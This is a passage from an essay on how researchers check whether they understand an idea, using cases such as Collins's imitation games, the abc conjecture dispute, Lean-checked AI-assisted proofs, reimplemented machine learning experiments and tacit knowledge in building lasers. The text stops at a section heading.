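Looking back, one of the reviewers was still proud of the nine-way split, which Wentworth had mostly accepted, but was less sure that the review had been useful. It was partly meant to correct some junior researchers' overly optimistic view of the work, and people had since discussed natural abstractions much less. The reviewer also regretted not conveying the main disagreement. The two sides hardly seemed to differ in the comments, yet Wentworth still wrote about the work far more optimistically than the reviewer felt. If they wrote the review again, the reviewer would focus on a few key points instead of trying to cover everything.

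### A second reader of the same work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, had separately been trying to understand the same ideas. He and Wentworth had arranged to share a flight, and mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours. Soares kept asking questions throughout.

His review describes the hope behind the hypothesis with his own example, predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting positions almost perfectly and had enough computing power could calculate it. Anyone else, whether a person or a superintelligence, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy. Any mind short of omniscience therefore has to use the concept of energy, and the hope is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are at least a little like it.

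To understand one of Wentworth's theorems, Soares tried it on small cases and found an apparent counterexample. Wentworth explained that the theorem needed infinitely many variables. Soares replied that the world contains only finitely many windows, so he couldn't see how the theorem applied to them. Working an example had got him a clear answer, but he had much less success when he asked how the theorems supported Wentworth's claims in English. He concluded that Wentworth had oversold his results, but allowed that he might have misread Wentworth.

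An example also settled an argument about markets. Wentworth thought markets were in some ways a better model of intelligence than single agents. He had told Filan that outsiders can't extract free money from an ideal market, even though it has no fixed preferences. The rate at which it will exchange Apple shares for Google shares, for example, depends on which traders have grown rich. He had also argued that a market will pass up certain gains. Soares reduced this to an example with two people, Alice and Bob. An alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. Then it offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares objected that sufficiently clever people would take both and even things out between themselves.

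Soares had made this point several times in abstract terms without getting it across. When he used an example with Alice and Bob, Wentworth seemed to change his mind on the spot. Soares later wrote up the conversation as a dialogue, and Wentworth said it hadn't misrepresented his views in any important way. Examples are also easier for strangers to check. Readers of the review noticed that Soares had mixed up the names in the second deal, and then that he had mixed them up again in his correction.

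Wentworth replied to the review that they had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. He agreed that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems, but doubted that this explained the whole difference between him and the reviewer. Another reader had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two and had never felt misled. Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative in those chats, and this reader thought someone who knew only the posts might well have got a different impression.

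### Blind versions

If the person who proposed an idea knows who restated it, they may judge the restatement kindly and may fill its gaps with their own knowledge. One remedy is to hide who wrote the restatement.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the best-known version of this exercise, the ideological Turing test, in 2011. He was responding to fellow economist Paul Krugman's suggestion that liberals could explain what conservatives believe but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. In Caplan's test, people answer questions as if they held the opposing view, and judges who really hold it try to tell them apart from genuine believers. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions contestants they can't see. In alignment, someone who expects the problem to be easy could answer as someone who expects it to be nearly hopeless.

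The test stops judges from being polite, but it measures whether someone can pass as a typical believer. If most people who accept the orthogonality thesis mistake it for a forecast, a reader who makes the same mistake will pass, and Bostrom, who proposed the thesis, might fail.

The test also needs a good number of judges. If nine judges each have a 70% chance of spotting an impostor and decide independently, there is still a 27% chance that no more than five are right, which would look much like guessing. Many alignment ideas don't have nine people who understand them well enough to judge.

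#### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has made the most thorough attempts to test scientific understanding this way. In 1972 he began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. By then he could talk physics with them over dinner, although he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the equipment.

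He called this ability "interactional expertise". *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines it as the ability to speak the language of a practice, and contrasts it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work.

They illustrate it with an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory with detectors four kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist had argued that the team needed to do more noise research on its 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that simply making the detector a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the required sensitivity.

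In his book, Collins stopped the transcript here and challenged readers to work out what he said next. If they couldn't, he wrote, they had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they felt they had followed his explanations. He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. It didn't, and the large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that power recycling could bring new noise, but called this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one. A reader of an alignment debate can take the same test by covering up the author's reply to an objection and trying to write it.

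*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two formal tests. In the first, a physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine more physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the judges, but Collins thought the result showed real understanding rather than a bluff.

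Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules of the test helped Collins. The rules banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones such as who had supervised his PhD, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. So the test showed that Collins could discuss gravitational-wave physics in words about as well as one physicist could.

By 2015 he was attending only about one meeting a year, and he took a harder test to see how much he had forgotten. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as why one might build a detector underground. Nine people answered them. Markers who didn't know whose answers they were reading gave each one 1 to 4 points, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

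| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

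The specialists rated Collins close to themselves and well above the other physicists, who scored barely higher than the social scientists. The social scientists who didn't know his work gave everyone about the same mark. If that is typical, praise from people who don't know the subject is very weak evidence that a restatement is right.

Collins gave himself 28, more than he gave the specialists, although he recognised only two of his own answers. On the question about building underground, he thought he was right and all the physicists were wrong. After many enquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. Physicists then worried about changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air around, which even a shallow tunnel would reduce. They had since decided that this effect was small and that the serious problem was ripples in the ground. Collins had missed this change,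 and he could not tell from his own understanding that his answer was out of date.

A short conversation would have corrected that. It bothered him more that he no longer knew many of the people involved. When a promising signal arrived in September 2015, he saved 104 emails about it from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He knew only about 20 of the senders, and without knowing the others he couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

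#### Can talk be enough?

Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has learned a subject only by talking could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They support this with imitation games in which blind people pretend to be sighted, and vice versa. The blind players do much better, presumably because they have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people have spent long listening to the blind. Collins and Evans expected the games to reveal the limits of the conjecture and were surprised when they didn't.

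Critics have challenged the idea on several grounds. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* raises the question of what it means to learn the language of a way of life that one can't fully take part in. Collins often cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Philosophers who criticize him answer that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that. Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debate this at length in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, where Selinger grants that Collins's evidence about learning through language is valuable. Another researcher found that people with more practical experience understood a field better. Collins and Evans reply that such people usually also spend more time talking about it.

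Other critics disagree about who should count as having interactional expertise. In their 2004 paper *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix object that Collins puts activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level, which could make the concept less valuable. Plaisance and Kennedy want to widen it to include anyone who can talk interestingly and productively with the experts. Collins and Evans resist this because many people wrongly believe they speak a field's language.

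Their answer gives readers a useful set of questions to ask themselves. How long have you spent talking with the people who do this work? Can you tell, unaided, which publications they take seriously? Which questions would you fail in an imitation game, and would those failures undermine what you want to say? Collins needed years of conversation to do well on questions like these, so someone who has read twelve posts and exchanged two emails should expect to fail some of them.

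### When long conversation doesn't bring agreement

In 2021 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated how hard alignment would be in a series of long text conversations moderated by Soares. Yudkowsky thought that any AI system able to do something drastic enough to save the world would have to search for plans in a way that made it dangerous. Ngo was much less sure. Ngo then wrote a summary of the discussion and Yudkowsky commented on it, which gave Ngo a way to check whether he had understood Yudkowsky's view. They published the transcripts and continued to disagree.

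The check may still have worked, since one can restate a view perfectly and still reject it. But Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo was missing something. He said Ngo would need to do homework exercises to grasp the concept of utility as Yudkowsky did, but that he didn't know how to prescribe them. He did suggest one kind, which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility and work out how to extract money from it. Ngo wanted to know what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky had no problem set to give him, as a physics teacher might give a student, so they had no agreed way to tell whether Ngo had misunderstood the idea or had understood it and found it unconvincing.

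Some people in the field have concluded that such exchanges achieve little, and that researchers who have tried them repeatedly without much effect are right to spend the time on work that is going better. Others find it absurd that leading thinkers still disagree about fundamentals when so much is at stake. Newcomers often get little from these exchanges too, because the best arguments may be deep in a comment thread.

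*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, an essay from before the Ngo-Yudkowsky conversations, suggests that people expect results too soon, because deep disagreements can take years to resolve. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson never really settled their debate over whether AI would improve in one sudden leap. But the wider debate progressed, especially after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reframed the question in a way that helped some people stop talking past each other. If the essay is right, an observer may learn more from a long dialogue than either participant does.

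### What an author's yes is worth

An author who approves a restatement confirms that it matches what they believe, which may not be what their argument shows. If a reader had told Wentworth, while he was still overexcited, that the Telephone theorem proves that distant parts of a system interact through low-dimensional summaries, he would probably have agreed. The reader would have understood Wentworth's view but still misunderstood the theorem. Somebody has to go through the proof to find that mistake, as the reviewers did.

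Authors also change their minds, sometimes without announcing it, so their approval of a restatement can go out of date. This is a reason to date published corrections. Politeness is harder to allow for. An author whose idea has few readers may be so pleased to have another that they leave small errors uncorrected, and those errors may matter most.

Many authors are unavailable because they have died, moved on to other work or become too busy. Later readers can instead test their own versions against a published restatement, but they can't ask questions, and its corrections cover only the mistakes its writer happened to make.

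Even a current, honest and well-informed yes from the proposer shows only that you can put the idea into words. Collins could talk about things he couldn't do, like the language model that explained a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. His 25 points out of 32 were poor evidence that he could calculate how deep to bury a detector.

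## Deriving, coding or formally proving a result again

A reader who restates an argument can leave out a step without noticing, and a friendly author who checks the restatement may not notice either. A reader who tries to rebuild the result usually gets stuck at the missing step, because the next one depends on it. Readers can rebuild a theorem by deriving it on paper or writing a computer-checked proof, and an experiment by writing their own code. Rebuilding can take weeks, while restating takes an hour or two, so it matters how much more rebuilding catches.

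### Deriving it with the text closed

The pendulum formula makes a small example. For a bob on a string of length L, Newton's second law gives

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ is the angle from the vertical and θ″ is its acceleration. The mass has already cancelled, so the reader can see why the bob's weight doesn't matter. But no combination of ordinary functions solves this equation, and a reader who has forgotten what comes next can't continue. The usual move is to replace sin θ with θ, which turns the motion into a cosine wave with period 2π√(L/g). When the string is horizontal, θ is about 1.57 and sin θ is 1, so the replacement makes the pull along the arc 57% too strong and the predicted swing too quick. The reader got stuck exactly where the formula stops being exact, which someone who only restated it could easily have missed.

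A reader can test their understanding of a research post by covering its argument and trying to derive it from the stated assumptions. When they get stuck, they uncover the next line, mark it and continue. The marked lines are the ones they hadn't understood, unless the author skipped a step there.

The weakness of this check is that readers mark their own work. Anyone can write "clearly" in place of a missing step, and some very good mathematicians have left such gaps unfilled for decades.

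### Gaps that experts missed

Around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led an Italian school that classified algebraic surfaces, which are surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Much of their work was deep and correct, but they trusted their geometric intuition and often left out definitions and details, so a reader could check a claim only by acquiring the same intuition. In 1904 Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about families of curves on a surface. Severi reported a gap in the proof in 1921, and neither of them ever closed it. The theorem was true, and Henri Poincaré had proved it by other methods in 1910. Other claims were false. In 1946 Severi said that a surface of degree six could have at most 52 nodes, which are points like the tip of a double cone, but Wolf Barth constructed one with 65 in 1996.

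Oscar Zariski had trained with the Italian geometers in Rome, and could presumably have passed an imitation game with them as judges. He found out how weak some of their proofs were when he tried to present them in a book published in 1935. He later wrote that he lost the "geometric paradise" he had been living in because of this work. He decided that the subject needed to be rebuilt with algebra, and spent much of his career rebuilding it.

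Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a mistake of his own in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. It was in a key lemma of a paper he wrote in the early 1990s. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but nobody saw the mistake. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be fixed, but he could prove a weaker one that was enough for the applications. He thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be right.

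The other error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument implying that the main theorem of a paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so nobody knew which of the two papers was mistaken. Until 2013, Voevodsky believed that his was right.

The seminar groups had presumably felt they understood the lemma, and they had applied it without trouble, because the corrected version gave nearly the same consequences. Using a result successfully is therefore weak evidence that someone has followed its proof.

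### The abc dispute

Voevodsky eventually agreed that he had been wrong, but the two sides in the dispute over the abc conjecture still disagree about which of them has misunderstood the argument.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factors. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 5, 3 and 2, so d is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds d by much. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε).

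In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Readers found one error within weeks. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* quotes Vesselin Dimitrov, who assumed two standard conjectures and derived infinitely many counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth paper. The theorem made a numerical claim, so people could test it without understanding the rest of the papers. Mochizuki accepted the correction and revised the paper.

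The central step has been much harder to settle. Mochizuki gives a simplified picture of it in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). Take two copies of the whole numbers and match each x in one copy with x^N in the other. Multiplication survives the matching, because (xy)^N = x^N y^N, but addition doesn't. Taking an Nth power also multiplies a number's logarithm by N. Mochizuki says that his theory can nevertheless describe both copies inside one container, with only a small error C. If h is the "height", a measure of size, of a curve built from a, b and c, this amounts to

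N·h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1)

so h can't be arbitrarily large, and a bound of this kind leads to the abc conjecture.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent about a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They then wrote that they saw no way to get from Theorem 3.11 of the third paper to Corollary 3.12. As they understood it, one can treat the many copies in the theory as the same object, but if one also tracks the factors by which the copies differ in scale, the inequality no longer gives any useful information. Mochizuki replied that the argument depends on keeping the copies apart, so they had refuted a simplified theory of their own. Scholze and Stix answered that they couldn't see what keeping them apart achieved.

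Scholze and Stix, two exceptionally able readers, restated Mochizuki's argument to him, and he listened attentively but rejected their restatement. When an author does this, either the readers have misunderstood the argument or they have understood it well enough to find a gap that the author doesn't see. Most number theorists who have expressed a view side with Scholze and Stix. A journal published by Mochizuki's institute printed his papers in 2021, but this changed few minds.

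People also disagree about whose job it is to fix this. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that this is the author's responsibility. Mochizuki says that people won't study his papers without some confidence that they are right, and can't gain that confidence without studying them. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) devotes a long section to what he regards as his critics' misunderstandings. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) agrees with Mochizuki that there are distinct versions of arithmetic to compare, but thinks that his own theory exhibits them and Mochizuki's papers do not. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted this.

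In 2026 Mochizuki was trying to settle the matter by writing the disputed step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He wanted to do this more to communicate the theory than to verify it, since nobody can misquote a formal record of its logic. In April he described the code for that step, the first of five planned stages, as "skeletal" and not yet fit for release.

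The conjecture itself may be settled sooner. On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had released only the Lean statements, with "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, in place of each proof. Even a complete proof of the conjecture wouldn't show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion.

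### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. People or AI systems can find the proof in any way they like, but they have to spell it out as a chain of elementary steps, each following from definitions, axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is missing or fails, no matter who wrote it.

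Scholze and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, on which they wanted to base a new approach to geometry and analysis. Scholze spent much of 2019 on the proof but still had some doubts, and he suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a formal check. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify the most doubtful part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

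The proof turned out to be right. Halfway through the formalisation, Scholze also reported that he had learned what made it work. When he issued the challenge, he hadn't understood why the argument had to move from the real numbers to a more unusual ring of series. The volunteers needed a well-known lemma from convex geometry, and when he saw how much of that geometry they had to formalise, he realised that the move turned a non-convex problem over the reals into a convex one over the integers. He said that he had never been able to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and that using Lean had helped him follow it.

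So even Scholze, who had written a correct proof and could restate and defend it, hadn't fully understood why it worked. He learned this by watching people break his argument into pieces, answering their questions and seeing what they needed. But when an AI system writes the Lean code, perhaps nobody goes through that process.

### The Riemann hypothesis, proved and not yet understood

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which holds that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

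The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

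On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines. It passed its checks the following day. At 200 lines a day, it would take about a year to read, while the original would take more than two centuries. Sernau's group also made an edition meant for human readers, which has 300,000 lines, so shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier to follow.

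Some of the proof's outline is already clear. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first shows that a sum over the primes can't rise too far above its expected value on certain long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would force the sum to rise further than that, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which draws on much of modern number theory. A reader can follow this outline in five minutes without knowing why the bound in the first part holds.

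Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, in which he tries to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean code leaves nothing unproved, so the proof lacks only an explanation that people can read.

Mathematicians have mostly said that the proof still needs to be explained. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge wrote that he still intended to do his best to understand the argument.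 His remark that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages received much press attention, but he later called the figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) called the certified Lean proof "inscrutable" and preferred to read Masullo's. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in Masullo's draft, so mathematicians did not yet know whether it worked.

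The gap is smaller for Fermat's Last Theorem, which an Anthropic model formalised in September 2026. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been formalising a more modern proof himself, explains on his blog Xena that the model followed an exposition published in 1995 (*FLT*, 2026). Anyone who wants to understand the argument can read that exposition instead of the model's 13 million lines. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, points out in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs used to serve as a proxy for human understanding. He proposes that mathematicians give good explanations the kind of credit they have given new proofs.

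### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

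A false statement like this does little harm, since nobody can prove it, but a true statement of the wrong theorem is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code that people might take as proof of the main result. Buzzard found that for around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise, so anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean" had misread it.

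The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof published with one of OpenAI's results on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone studying the written argument can't rely on it to show that the argument is correct.

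The Riemann proof avoided most of this because the statement was much older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and specialists had examined it before there was a proof to certify. Alignment has hardly any statements that were formalized and examined in advance like this. Wentworth expected his definitions to change, and even a Lean proof of his Telephone theorem wouldn't have supported the claim about low-dimensional summaries that he drew from it.

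Writing the formal statement may still be worthwhile, even if nobody proves it. For example, someone who has mistaken the orthogonality thesis for a forecast would write down a probability, and anyone who knows the thesis could see at once that it doesn't belong there.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed effort to formalise the whole subject would probably do lasting damage. The risk may be greater in a young field, where researchers agree on fewer definitions than mathematicians do.

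### Rebuilding an experiment

Many alignment results are experiments on neural networks, and Lean can't check what an experiment means. Readers can instead write their own code from the paper's description, without looking at the published code. They will get stuck wherever they don't know which layer to measure, what to average over or what counts as a success. Running the published code tests understanding much less, because anyone can get the same graph without knowing what the axes mean. The same is true if an AI agent writes the code without the reader's involvement.

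Predicting the result before looking helps catch this. The reader writes down which way each number should go and roughly how far, then does the same for a variation not tested in the paper. But a reader can understand an idea and still predict wrongly. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. The neuroscientists picked the real one only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Language models averaged 81%, perhaps because they had learned patterns in the literature, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding too. Predictions are most informative when two interpretations of an experiment imply different results.

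A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. To score a feature, one language model writes a label for it, and another tests how well the label predicts when the feature is active in new text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that trained networks scored about the same as networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a network learned anything, though many readers had taken high scores as a sign that the method had found what a network had learned. The labels may still be accurate, because the features in the random networks probably reflect patterns in the input text.

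Another group rebuilt an interpretability result and added a proof. The task was to combine two ways of rearranging five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 pairs. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on this task and concluded that the networks turned each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same task and concluded that the networks used subgroups, which are smaller sets of rearrangements closed under combination. Both accounts had supporting evidence, and a reader could have restated either one perfectly.

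Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross returned to the problem in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, presented at a conference in 2025. They trained networks again, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and used it to combine parts of both. Then they turned their explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. They have to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so an incomplete explanation leads to a lower guaranteed accuracy. The proof also has to be quicker than trying all 14,400 pairs, because trying every pair would establish the accuracy without explaining how the network works.

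Their proof ran three times faster than trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. Using only the earlier explanations, they couldn't get a useful guarantee. The patterns described in the 2023 account were there in the networks, but they didn't settle how the networks got from them to the answer, so readers who took that account as the complete algorithm had read too much into it. The new explanation also has limits, since more than half the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. These networks have a single hidden layer, and nobody can yet do the same for a large language model.

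Failure is harder to interpret in experiments than in proofs. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%), as he reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). From the failures alone, he couldn't tell whether he had misunderstood a paper, its authors had left something out, or the result was wrong. When he emailed authors for help, he succeeded 85% of the time if they replied and 4% if they didn't, although authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

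## Skills that written papers fail to pass on

Some authors answered Raff's emails, and an author who replies can often supply a missing detail in a sentence. But scientists also learn things from one another that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this "tacit knowledge", and began one of his books from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

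*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay on the term, discusses two of Polanyi's examples. People can pick out a face they know from among a thousand others, but usually can't say how. They also ride bicycles without knowing the rule for staying upright, which Polanyi wrote out. A rider moving at speed v who tips over by an angle α should steer into a curve of radius r, where

r ∝ v²/α

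so someone going twice as fast needs a curve four times as wide. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and nobody could work it out in time to use it. A physicist could restate the rule, derive it from Newton's laws and still fall off.

### Learning to build a laser

Harry Collins, the sociologist who later took part in an imitation game with gravitational-wave physicists, began by studying how scientists learn to build a new device, the TEA laser. This is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. The laboratory kept the device secret for two years before announcing it in early 1970.

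Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he asked each group he found for the names of others, and identified seven laboratories this way. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original ones. He found no others. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at five in North America.

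A working TEA laser is easy to recognize, so Collins didn't have to rely on whether people felt they had understood. He said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful groups had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

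In the interview he explained one thing that the readers didn't know, which was that the capacitor had to be close to the laser's top electrode. The circuit diagram showed the two connected. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. A long wire has a high inductance, which means it opposes sudden changes in current, and the laser needed a very sudden one. People who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a frame too.

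The diagram was correct, and its readers read it correctly. A circuit diagram shows what connects to what, so anyone trained to use one ignores the lengths of the lines.

Visits often failed as well, partly because the hosts didn't fully understand their own lasers. One of the developers had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left builders with the impression that they had to follow them very precisely. One group found the machining impossible, but a second British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

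Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. Those in small laboratories worried that larger ones would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Visitors therefore learned only what they knew to ask about. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough "to enable anyone else to do it".

The study covered too few laboratories to show how often reading alone would fail. Collins doesn't say how many groups relied entirely on written sources or how hard they tried, and he accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. But these were trained physicists who wanted the device to work, and it was small and fairly cheap. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

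### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Collins found a longer delay among the gravitational-wave physicists. They wanted mirrors with a high "quality factor", or Q, which measures how slowly an object stops vibrating after something sets it ringing. If it vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves in a time

t = (ln 2 / π) × (Q / f)

The sapphire crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. With a Q of 4×10⁸, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve, compared with less than five minutes with a Q of 5×10⁷.

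Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 4×10⁸ for the quality factor (Q) of sapphire. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia also tried, but for about twenty years nobody outside Moscow got above about 5×10⁷. Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that some Western physicists doubted the figures, while others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, perhaps grown for military use.

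Experimenters hang a sapphire crystal a few centimetres long in a loop of thread, pump out the air, set the crystal ringing with an electric field and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. This is harder than it sounds because energy leaks into the thread, the clamp that holds it and whatever air remains. The experimenters are measuring the Q of the crystal and its suspension together, so every leak makes the measured Q lower than the sapphire's own.

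In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and he and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over eight days. In mid-June they measured a Q of more than 10⁸, the first such result in the West. They then got a similar figure from sapphire grown in America, so the Russian crystals didn't explain the result. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

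Groups could also succeed without contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results, using tungsten wire instead of thread.

### Five things a visit can pass on

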